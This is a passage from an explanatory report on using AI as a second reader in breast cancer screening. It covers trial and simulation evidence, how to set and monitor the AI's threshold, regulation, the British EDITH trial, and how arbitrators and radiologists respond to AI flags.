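The two periods were also almost five years apart, and the hospital screened 64% more women in the second. If more of them were older, or had waited longer since their last mammogram, detection would have risen even without AI. Waiting times do vary. Capio S:t Göran's quality report for 2025 gives an average of 25.5 months between invitations, against a target of 24.

Later results, which Dembrower presented in September 2025, are more favourable. Nicholls reports that recalls had fallen by 26% and cancer detection had risen by 12.2%, but gives no counts or dates for the comparison. The hospital now performs about 54,700 screening examinations a year, nearly as many as in the whole trial, so full yearly counts would soon make the effect on recalls and detection much clearer.

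The practical benefits are easier to believe. Reading time fell by 36%, less than the half one might expect, partly because more cases went to consensus. Dembrower told Imaging Technology News that radiologists no longer worked evenings and weekends, and that the hospital's clinic for women with symptoms had cut its wait for a mammogram from five or six weeks to nothing. These would be good reasons to keep the arrangement even if detection stayed the same. But interval cancers could rise without affecting any of these figures, so the hospital needs to count them too.

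### A Dutch simulation with longer follow-up

Dutch researchers instead used old mammograms whose outcomes were already known. In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran the AI system Transpara on 42,236 consecutive mammograms taken from 42,100 women between 2016 and 2018, then used the national cancer registry to find out who had developed cancer over the following four years.

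Of 580 mammograms linked to a cancer, 291 were from women whose cancer the programme found at that screen, 102 were followed by an interval cancer, and 187 were followed by a cancer found later. The simulation recalled every woman flagged by either the first radiologist or the AI.

The combination of one radiologist and AI missed nine of the 291 screen-detected cancers, but it also flagged 29 of the women who developed interval cancers and 38 of those whose cancers were found later. Its sensitivity for all 580 cancers was 60.2%, which was 8.4 percentage points higher than that of double reading. Recalls rose from 1,244 (2.9%) to 2,112 (5.0%).

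The 29 interval cancers are 28% of the total, close to the 20% to 25% that reviewers usually classify as missed. Many of these tumours were therefore plausibly visible on the screening mammogram, but a recall might not have found them. The simulation counts a flag as correct if the woman later had cancer, whereas a clinic might have examined her and found nothing, as happened to some of the Norwegian women who later developed interval cancers.

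The simulation probably overstates the rise in recalls. The double-reading figure comes from the programme's real decisions, made after the radiologists had resolved their disagreements, while the simulation had no arbitration. The Stockholm figure comparable with the simulated recall rate is therefore the flag rate of 8.9%, not the recall rate of 2.8%. Arbitration would lower the Dutch recall rate, but also the gain in sensitivity, because arbitrators would decide not to recall some of the 67 women with later cancers. Van Winkel and colleagues accordingly call for an effective arbitration process. Their 8.4-point gain in sensitivity is best read as an upper limit on what the same AI could add at that threshold.

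The researchers also argue that the cancers AI flagged but doctors diagnosed only later were clinically important. Allegretto, in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, reports that 57 of 61 such cancers (93%) were invasive at diagnosis, compared with 194 of the 291 screen-detected cancers (67%). The comparison is a little unfair, because the later-diagnosed cancers had had more time to grow, and some may still have been in situ when the AI flagged them. The researchers add that finding these cancers earlier would not increase overdiagnosis, since all of them were eventually diagnosed anyway. That argument is convincing for the interval cancers, most of which cause symptoms, but weaker for cancers found at a later screen, because screening may have overdiagnosed some of those.

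Radboudumc, the university hospital that led the study, concludes that AI is good enough to replace the second radiologist in the Netherlands and could save several million euros a year. The Dutch programme was not using it when the study came out. Mann, the radiologist who led the research, says this is because the national computer system is not ready and would need funding.

### Which radiologist to replace

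The effect of replacing one radiologist with AI depends on which reader it replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, tested replacing either the first or the second reader, with the same AI threshold. The second readers were more experienced and more accurate. Replacing the second reader led to fewer recalls and false alarms than standard double reading, but it also missed some cancers that the second reader would have caught.

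English services may face the same problem. In the data from Quinn and colleagues, second readers caught more of the cancers that their colleagues missed than first readers did, so removing the second reader would risk missing more cancers than removing the first. The Stockholm trial kept the first reader, but its hospital gave each mammogram to whoever was available, so the first and second readers were probably about equally skilled. A service that usually gives the second reading to its best radiologists should either use AI for the first reading or change its rota so that those radiologists do as many of the remaining human readings as possible.

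## Setting the AI reader's threshold and watching it in use

Once a service has decided which human reading to replace, it has to choose the AI's threshold. The manufacturer can suggest one, but the same threshold can produce very different numbers of flags at different hospitals, so the service needs to test any threshold on its own images.

### Choosing a threshold from old mammograms

A service usually chooses the threshold using mammograms taken several years ago, because it already knows which of those women developed cancer. The AI scores all the mammograms, and the service counts how many cancers and how many healthy women the AI would have flagged at each of a range of thresholds. If the service also has the first reader's original decisions, it can estimate how many cases would go to arbitration by counting how often that reader and the AI would have disagreed.

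In the invented programme of 10,000 women, 110 had a cancer that came to light at the screen or within three years. Suppose the first reader flagged 450 women, including 76 of those with cancer. The two human readers together flagged 86 of the cancers, and they disagreed on 340 mammograms. An AI that gives scores from 0 to 100 might produce these results:

| Threshold | Women the AI flags | Cancers the AI flags | Healthy women the AI flags | Cancers flagged by the first reader or the AI | Disagreements |
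|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 300 | 70 (64%) | 230 | 84 | 480 |
| 55 | 600 | 80 (73%) | 520 | 88 | 690 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 88 (80%) | 1,112 | 94 | 1,190 |

The threshold determines every number in its row. The AI is most sensitive at 40, but the pair flags only six more cancers there than at 55 and needs 500 more arbitrations. Arbitrators would probably dismiss some of those six. At 70, the pair needs fewer arbitrations but flags two fewer cancers than the human readers did.

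For the Stockholm trial, Dembrower and colleagues set the AI threshold at the score where one radiologist plus AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. They used 6,625 examinations made at two local hospitals between 2012 and 2015 to find that score, which was 53.4, and kept it for the whole trial. In the invented programme, the same rule gives a threshold of about 55, where one radiologist plus AI flags 88 cancers, compared with 86 for two radiologists.

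The Stockholm collection contained a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. This makes sensitivity easier to measure, but a service using such a collection has to calculate the flag rates for women with and without cancer separately. Otherwise it will overestimate how many women the AI will flag in practice.

The paper gives the actual gain as 6%, although the trial's main result was 4%, and concludes that hospitals may need to recalibrate the AI repeatedly. This advice is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence for it because the difference between the 2% target and the 4% result could be due to chance.

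To limit the workload, Kelly and colleagues in London wanted the AI's flag rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the number with two human readers. In the invented programme, a threshold of 55 meets both limits and a threshold of 40 meets neither.

The Stockholm rule set no limit on workload, and the London limits would allow an AI that flags few cancers. A service should probably set both a minimum for cancers flagged and a maximum for arbitrations. If no threshold meets both, the AI is not good enough for that service.

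The right threshold may also depend on whether a woman has had a mammogram before. In the larger British study of old mammograms, the first reader flagged 11.8% of women at their first screen and the AI flagged 7.1%. Judging from the overall figures, the first reader flagged about 4.5% at later screens and the AI about 6.4%. Human readers flag a much smaller share of women once they have earlier images to compare, while Google's AI uses only the four current ones. A service could therefore consider a higher threshold for later screens, where most of the AI's additional false flags occur.

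### Two months of silent reading in London

A service can run an AI reader silently before relying on it. The AI reads new mammograms as they arrive, but its output does not affect any woman's care. Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 screening sites in two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. They obtained 9,266 usable cases, in which the services found 73 cancers.

The researchers set each service's threshold using its own old images, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, they saw that the AI was flagging far too many women and raised both thresholds.

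| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original threshold** | | |
| Mammograms | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| Flagged by AI | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Flagged by first reader | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| **Raised threshold** | | |
| Mammograms | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| Flagged by AI | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Flagged by first reader | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The change brought the first service just within the two-point limit. At the second, the AI's flagging rate was still 5.3 points higher than the first reader's, so that service would have needed at least one more adjustment before using the AI in practice.

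The AI distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as well on the new images as on the old ones. In both sets, it gave a randomly chosen breast with a screen-detected cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy breast about 98% of the time. The scores had shifted upwards as a whole, which a new threshold can correct. A new threshold would not have helped if the AI had started to rank cancers below harmless shadows.

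Kelly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shift: newer X-ray machines, more selective human readers, and a change in the mix of women. A service could avoid part of the problem by using its most recent images, but those have the shortest follow-up. Images from three or four years ago are probably a reasonable compromise if the service still has the same machines.

### Why missed cancers show up later than extra flags

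A service can count the mammograms its AI reader flags every day, but it finds few cancers. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, the English programme screened 1.82 million women in 2018–19 and found 15,285 cancers, or 8.4 per thousand. At that rate, a service that screens 25,000 women a year would find 17 or 18 cancers a month among about 2,100 mammograms.

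If the AI's flag rate at this service rose from 6% to 9%, the monthly number of flags would go from about 126 to 189. Chance alone rarely moves that number by more than about 20, so the service would notice the rise within two weeks.

If the AI's sensitivity for screen-detected cancers fell from 91% to 81%, it would flag 14 or 15 cancers in a month with 18, instead of 16 or 17. But an AI that had not changed would still flag 14 or fewer in about 1 in 14 such months, so one month with a low count is weak evidence that sensitivity has fallen.

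Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the English detection rate it would take 18,000 to 24,000, or about nine to eleven months of screening at this service. This measurement includes only cancers detected at screening, and a cancer that both the AI and the remaining human reader miss may take three years to be found.

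Under England's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, a service whose cancer detection falls below the acceptable level should examine the last three years of data together. This is reasonable for human readers, who seldom all change at once, but too slow for an AI reader, because one faulty update could affect every mammogram from the day it is installed.

Ten services of this size would together find about 175 cancers a month, so by pooling their results they could measure the sensitivity of a shared AI system in roughly one month instead of nine to eleven. They would still need to look at each service separately, because the effect of a new machine at one of them could easily go unnoticed in the pooled figures.

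A steady flag rate is only partly reassuring, since the AI could flag more harmless shadows and fewer cancers without changing the total. A rise does not always mean the AI is at fault, because the service may have screened more women with cancer. It helps to compare the AI with the human readers on the same women and to count first screens separately.

### New machines and new software

In Kelly and colleagues' study of old mammograms, how often the AI flagged women depended on the X-ray machine. It flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older model and 10.9% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's newer model. For every 10,000 women screened, that would mean about 460 more flags, most of them false.

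A service that replaces its mammography machines should treat the AI as unproven on the new ones. The safest course is to go back to two human readers for a few weeks while the AI reads the same mammograms without affecting decisions, and then set a threshold for the new machine. The threshold controls how many mammograms the AI flags, but its sensitivity remains uncertain until there have been enough cancers to measure it. Other services with the same machine may already have useful data.

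New software is easier to test, whether it changes the AI or how the mammography machine processes its images. A service can keep a fixed collection of old mammograms, including a few hundred with proven cancers, and run them through the new version before installing it. If the new version clears cancers that the old one flagged, the service will know within a day. To test a change in image processing, the service must reprocess the unprocessed image files, which many services may not have kept.

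In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues wrote that no quality assurance procedures existed for detecting and correcting this kind of drift, and called their absence one of the main barriers to using AI. Until national procedures exist, each service will have to write its own. These procedures should at least state who may change the threshold, what evidence that person needs, and when the service must go back to two human readers.

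### Mammograms the AI cannot read

AI readers accept only some mammograms. The Google system rejects examinations of women with breast implants, images below a certain resolution, and examinations with more or fewer than the standard four views. It also rejects examinations that the first reader has marked to be repeated because of poor image quality.

*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that about 8.7% of cases in a companion study of British mammograms still needed two human readers. For a service that screens 25,000 women a year, that is nearly 2,200 second readings. The London test left out a larger share, 1,612 of 10,878 cases (15%), but some involved high-risk women the researchers never intended to include.

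Technical failures seem to be less common. In the Stockholm trial, the AI produced a result for every woman included, while the second radiologist's reading was missing for 124.

The most dangerous failure is an unnoticed one in which the AI returns no result, the screening software treats that as a clearance, and the woman gets an all-clear after a single reading. The software should hold every case until two readings are recorded, and send it to a second human reader if the AI cannot supply one.

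English services were poorly equipped for this at the time of the London study. Eight of the nine services that the researchers interviewed still relied on paper to show which reading came next. The national screening software could not automatically record an AI result, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not provide.

A short outage of the AI reader should do little harm. In London, the AI's result was typically ready 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human reading took about two days, so a service could go without the AI for a day without delaying anyone's letter.

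A long breakdown is a bigger problem. A service that screens 25,000 women a year with two human readers has 50,000 readings, enough for ten people to meet the English minimum of 5,000 each. With AI as one reader, about 27,000 human readings remain, enough for five people. If the service then has to withdraw the AI for several months, those five will have almost twice as much to read. A service should arrange help from neighbouring services before it lets its second readers go.

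### Approval and responsibility

An AI reader needs approval as a medical device, and it needs the screening programme's permission to replace a human reader. In the European Union, a CE mark indicates device approval and allows a company to sell the software for a stated purpose. The mark does not show that a threshold suits a particular hospital, or override a programme's rule that two people must read every mammogram.

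A product approved to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist may not be approved to read independently, and its approval may not cover every woman or every kind of image. A service should check these limits before signing a contract and whenever the manufacturer changes the software. Kelly and colleagues recommend that regulators approve some changes in advance, under a plan that states what the manufacturer may alter and how it must test the result.

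Responsibility for an AI reading is less clear. In England, guidance makes the director of breast screening accountable for the quality of the service. It does not mention AI, but nothing in it would transfer this duty to a manufacturer. A director who adopts an AI reader should therefore expect to answer for its mistakes as well as the staff's, and needs the authority to switch it off.

### The position in late 2026

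England still requires two human readers, so a service cannot replace one with AI outside research. The UK National Screening Committee's *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) limited AI to research. It told services to get approval from their commissioners and the relevant research committee, and to contact their regional quality assurance team for advice. A review for the committee that year found too little good evidence to recommend AI for reading mammograms.

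Sweden's national guidelines describe reading by two radiologists, but Capio Sankt Göran Hospital has used one radiologist plus AI in routine screening since 2023, so the guidelines evidently leave room for local decisions. In Denmark, the Capital Region began using AI in routine screening in late 2021 to decide which mammograms need a second human reader.

Germany has been more cautious about removing human readers. Its screening rules have long required two doctors to read each mammogram independently. Twelve German screening sites used AI in a large study between 2021 and 2023 but kept both human readings.

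Adoption in one country is therefore a poor guide to what is allowed in another, and a hospital that "uses AI" may still do as many human readings as before. The European Commission guideline advises against replacing double reading with one reader supported by AI, but this recommendation does not bind national programmes.

### The EDITH trial

Britain hopes to settle the question with a randomised trial called EDITH. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a planned start in April 2025, and the trial's registration later gave May 2026. Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that the trial began in November 2026 in Cambridgeshire, the first of about 30 sites. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million.

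The ISRCTN registration *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a trial of 660,000 women in three equal groups. In one group, two people read each mammogram. In another, AI replaces the second reader, and in the third, AI helps decide how many people read each mammogram. The researchers randomise whole clinic days, so all women who attend a centre on the same day are in the same group. Each centre uses one AI system, which the researchers also assign at random.

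If the AI cannot read a woman's mammogram, two people read it instead, but she still counts in her original group. This strengthens the design because the results will show how the whole arrangement performs, including on mammograms the AI cannot read.

The trial also has a safeguard against a surprise like the one in London. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, each centre may begin with a short period in which two people read the mammograms as usual and the AI reads them too. This gives the centre a chance to find a badly set threshold before the AI replaces a reader, although the two readers may take the AI's result into account during this period.

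Women are included in EDITH unless they opt out. The May version of the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) said that at least two human experts would make the final decisions about cancer detection. The November version says only that at least one human expert will look at every image. The newer wording is more accurate, because one person and the AI can clear a mammogram together.

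The main measures are cancer detection and recall. The researchers want to know whether AI finds at least one more cancer per thousand women, or about 220 more in a group of 220,000. They will accept at most two extra recalls per thousand, a strict limit that is about a twentieth of England's usual recall rate.

An AI arrangement that found the same number of cancers with less work would not meet the detection target, but it might still satisfy the NHS. Zhang reports that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

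None of this will help services that are short of readers now. Xi and Golden put the British shortage of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The registration gives November 2028 as the end of enrolment, but CNA reports that the trial will involve women over the next three years, which would take it to late 2029. The first analysis will cover detection and recall but not interval cancers. A full three-year count of those would be possible in late 2031 at the earliest, and perhaps not until late 2032. By then, the manufacturers will probably have replaced the software versions that the trial tested. The researchers plan to develop a method for monitoring AI during a national rollout, and the NHS would need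 this method to judge whether the trial's results still apply to the newer ones.

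## How arbitrators judge a disagreement with AI

An AI reader may flag a cancer that no human reader noticed, but the programme will find it only if the arbitrators recall the woman. Researchers who simulate AI reading on old mammograms usually have to guess what arbitrators would decide. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases and then checked which women had developed cancer.

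### Before and after arbitration in two London centres

The mammograms came from 50,000 women, 25,000 at each of two NHS centres in London, most of them screened in 2016. After exclusions, mainly of mammograms the AI could not read, 45,602 women remained. The researchers ran Google's AI on these women's mammograms and compared using the original decisions of the first and second readers with using the first reader's original decision and the AI's. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the second arbitrated every flagged case.

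The arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers, who worked in pairs. Only one of them had used AI before, so they all watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 practice cases with known outcomes. In each arbitration, they looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the two readers' decisions. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores.

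The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The table shows the share of these cancers that at least one reader flagged and the share still due for recall after arbitration.

| | Number | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human plus AI, before | Human plus AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 352 | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
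| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not flagged or recalled (specificity) | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged 473 cancers, 70 more than the two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was only nine (356 against 347). The number of interval cancers flagged fell from 44 to 12 with AI and from 21 to 8 with two humans.

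AI still passed the study's main test, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points in sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with AI (confidence interval: 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher), so even a loss of one point is unlikely. This is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader at these centres without harming detection, but not that it finds cancers earlier. The result may also depend on the X-ray machine. On Siemens images, which made up less than 1% of the AI's training data, double reading with AI caught two fewer of 35 cancers. That difference could easily be due to chance, but Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

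AI reduced recalls only at the first centre, from 4.3% to 3.7%, probably because this centre recalled women directly when both readers flagged them. Two human readers probably agree on more false alarms than a human and an AI do. With AI as the second reader, more of those false alarms became disagreements, which the arbitrators could dismiss. The second centre already sent every flagged case to arbitration, and its recall rate hardly changed.

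The arbitrators worked outside normal hours on cases where their decisions could not affect any patient. This may have made them less careful, or less worried about missing a cancer. Even with two human readers, they dismissed 26 screen-detected cancers that the real service had recalled and diagnosed. The comparison is still fair, because the same people arbitrated both arrangements under the same conditions, but the losses might be smaller in a working clinic.

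### Why they rejected correct flags

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer: 13 with screen-detected, 28 with interval and 52 with next-round cancers. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged.

| Outcome | Women the AI flagged | Women not recalled | Share not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 105 | 80 | 76% |
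| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

Arbitration kept nearly all the cancers that the service had found at the time. Among the other women, it dismissed flags on those who later developed cancer about as often as flags on those who were healthy. This is less surprising given that the later cancers are, by definition, ones that human readers and arbitrators had already failed to find from the same images.

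Many of the 93 correct flags were also correct only by luck. Among the 84 women whose cancer had a known position, the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one but not the other. An arbitrator who dismisses a harmless shadow marked by the AI has judged it correctly, even if there is a tumour elsewhere in the breast.

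The AI's false marks may have made its correct marks less convincing. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a case in which the AI marked only the wrong place must have at least one false mark. But in the 20 women with both true and false marks, an arbitrator who could see that one mark was wrong had some reason to doubt the others.

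Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbitrators. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The arbitrators said that the earlier images changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases that had them, and in 60% of all arbitrated cases that had them. A suspicious area that has not changed for three years is usually harmless, but some cancers grow slowly. Google's AI does not use earlier images, so the arbitrators may have thought they had information that it lacked.

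Low trust is harder to separate from the other reasons. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, but they had just disagreed with it, so their dissatisfaction adds little evidence of low trust. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat" trusted the AI, the second-lowest of five answers. Twelve called it unreliable because it flagged too many calcium specks, and twelve called it unreliable in cases with earlier images.

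The complaint about calcium specks fits evidence from other AI systems. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 mammograms of healthy Norwegian women that two AI systems had both placed in the top 5% for risk. Calcium specks alone accounted for about 70% of the findings the systems had marked, but only 25% of the findings in 120 high-scoring women with cancer. Most of the London arbitrators' cases were also women without cancer (8,148 of 8,732), so it was reasonable for them to be fairly sceptical.

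### Which rejections were reasonable

A fair test of a dismissal is whether a careful radiologist would have recalled the woman based on the images. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. The study examined 61 screen-detected cancers for which at least one of two AI systems had scored both previous mammograms, taken two and four years before diagnosis, in the top 10%. Two radiologists then reviewed those mammograms, knowing where the cancer had later appeared.

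Two years before diagnosis, each system had marked the right place in 35 cases. Even with hindsight, the radiologists saw no reason for recall in 31 of one system's 35 cases and 29 of the other's. Four years before diagnosis, the systems had marked the right place in 26 and 27 cases, and the radiologists judged 89% of these not worth recalling. The AI may respond to patterns that people cannot see. The sample may exaggerate this because it contains only cancers with high scores on both earlier screens. Both reviewers also worked at the hospital where the mammograms had been read.

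In a review of interval cancers in Bergen, Moshina and colleagues found that AI had correctly marked 16 of 46 cancers on tomosynthesis images. Ten of those 16 were either obvious or showed suspicious signs in hindsight, so a reader who checked the AI's marks might well have recalled the women.

These reviews allow a rough estimate of how many avoidable mistakes the London arbitrators made. The AI had marked the right place in about half of the 80 later cancers that they dismissed, or around 40. The arbitrators made about four avoidable mistakes if 11% of those were visible enough to recall, as for one of the Norwegian systems, and about 25 if 63% were, as in Bergen. Most of the 80 dismissals were therefore probably reasonable. The 13 screen-detected cancers are clearer mistakes, because the service had recalled those women on the same images.

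Recall would not have guaranteed an earlier diagnosis either. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 26% of the women with interval cancers had their previous screening mammograms discussed at a consensus meeting. About half of these women then had further tests, which found no cancer.

An AI flag can be useful evidence even when the arbitrator sees nothing. Excluding screen-detected cancers, 3.3% of the women whom the AI flagged in London developed cancer by the end of follow-up, compared with 0.6% of those it cleared. An arbitrator who uses the AI only to locate places on the image ignores this difference. The fivefold increase in risk deserves some weight, but it does not justify a recall by itself. The AI flagged 30 healthy women for every later cancer it flagged, and about 55 for every one it marked in the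 right place, whereas about one in five women recalled in English screening has cancer.

Arbitration also did not lose unusually many cancers for the number of false alarms it removed. With two human readers, it removed about 2,330 false alarms and lost 56 cancers, or 42 false alarms for each cancer. With AI, it removed about 3,860 and lost 117, or 33 for each. Both ratios are slightly better than the 20 to 30 that a service should probably expect.

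### AI flags and radiologists' flags in Stockholm

In the Stockholm trial by Dembrower and colleagues, arbitrators recalled 87 of the 1,898 women flagged by AI alone, and 19 of those recalled had cancer. In 2025, the researchers published a closer analysis of 54,991 women from the trial. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the third is their product.

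| Who flagged the woman | Share recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The arbitrators were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI, although the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per thousand. They also gave more weight to a second radiologist's agreement than to the AI's. They recalled 57% of the women flagged by two radiologists, almost none of whom had cancer, but only 39% of those flagged by a radiologist and the AI, a quarter of whom had cancer.

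The arbitrators' low recall of women flagged only by AI looks like distrust, but the percentages cannot prove it. Suppose the AI flags 20 obvious cancers that both radiologists missed and 1,800 shadows that any radiologist can recognise as harmless. The arbitrators would be right to recall very few women, and most of those they recalled would have cancer. Whether arbitrators actually dismissed too many women depends on how many of those women had cancer, and the follow-up that could show this has not been published. The researchers say that low recall may reflect fainter signs rather than mistrust. It may also reflect the arbitrators' knowledge that two colleagues had cleared the mammogram.

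In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and the AI read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and the AI alone flagged 861. The consensus meeting recalled 149 of these women (17%) and found ten cancers. That is 12 cancers per thousand women flagged by the AI alone, barely more than the ten in Stockholm, although the German meeting recalled nearly four times as large a share of these women. Recalling more of them may therefore find few extra cancers. The evidence is weak, though, because ten cancers is a small number and the German AI flagged women more readily.

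The cancers that only AI flagged in Germany were also mostly less aggressive. All nine invasive ones were luminal A-like, meaning their cells were hormone-sensitive and divided slowly. In Stockholm, by contrast, arbitrators recalled one woman whom only AI had flagged, and her 9 mm tumour had already spread to a lymph node.

How often arbitrators uphold a flag also varies widely when AI is not involved. An abstract by Robinson and Johnston in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes 815 disagreements between human readers at a unit in Northern Ireland. The unit's consensus meetings recalled 38% of the women and found 40 cancers. A service that wants to know whether its arbitrators undervalue AI should compare how often they uphold AI-only flags and single human flags in its own records, since figures from elsewhere will be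 misleading.

### When readers trust AI too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it, while "algorithmic aversion" is the tendency to reject the advice. Experiments on mammography more often find automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both.

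The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

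These drops are alarming, but the danger in screening is probably smaller, because the researchers made up the suggestions and first taught the radiologists to trust them. The radiologists also had to choose an exact category, which is easier to influence than a decision on recall. The experiment still shows that experience gives only partial protection.

Newer work with a real AI system suggests that readers rely on it mainly when it finds nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers judge 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. For 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images with AI.

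False AI marks did much less harm. For 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that the readers saw a score beside each mark and took a low one as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* illustrates a case in which the AI gave three harmless areas scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it.

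*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same asymmetry in double reading. Three Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms and held consensus discussions, first without AI and later with it. After seeing the AI's output, the readers changed a flag to a clearance 168 times and a clearance to a flag only six times. In 57 of the 168 changes, the woman had cancer.

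After consensus, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. Half the women in the study had cancer, which had made the radiologists unusually ready to flag cases. The AI's threshold was meant for ordinary screening, so using it led them to flag fewer. In a real programme, where nearly all the women are healthy, a similar change might prevent many needless recalls, but a programme that introduced AI to find more cancers would find fewer.

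Other experiments have found that AI helps radiologists. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reported that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Automation bias can lead radiologists into errors when the AI is wrong, but a good system may be right often enough to outweigh those errors.

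Readers could both over-rely and under-rely on AI if they trust it more to rule cancer out than to find it. That belief would be natural, because most AI flags are false alarms and almost all AI clearances are correct. But it might lead arbitrators to dismiss a cancer that a human reader flagged because the AI cleared it. The London percentages imply that human readers flagged and the AI cleared 17 screen-detected cancers, of which the arbitrators dismissed 11. These cancers may simply have been faint, and 17 is too few to be sure. Services should still audit such cases separately, because encouraging arbitrators to trust AI more could make this error more common.

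Hiding the AI's output from the first human reader prevents automation bias at that stage, but not in arbitration, where someone has to see both opinions.

### What might help

Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should state what kind of abnormality it has found and how confident it is. Confidence scores alone are unlikely to be enough, because the Stockholm arbitrators had them and still dismissed 95% of the AI-only flags. Explanations may do more to protect against wrong advice. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reported an experiment in which six radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading. Heat maps of the areas behind the AI's judgement roughly halved that share. The experiment does not show that heat maps would help arbitrators accept a correct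 flag on a sign they cannot see.

Radiologists are usually advised to read the images before looking at the AI's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the protection that takes the least effort. His experiment gives this advice little support. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who had made a first judgement still switched to the wrong advice in 34% of cases. Reading first is worth doing because it takes so little effort, but a service should not rely on it.

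Giving the AI earlier images is probably the most promising technical change, because it addresses a weakness that arbitrators can see. In the Norwegian review of healthy women with high AI scores, radiologists called 93% of the mammograms normal when they had earlier images and 58% when they did not. An AI that could also compare images over time should raise fewer false alarms, and its remaining flags would deserve more trust. Its developers would need to check that it does not learn to clear slow-growing cancers because they have changed little.

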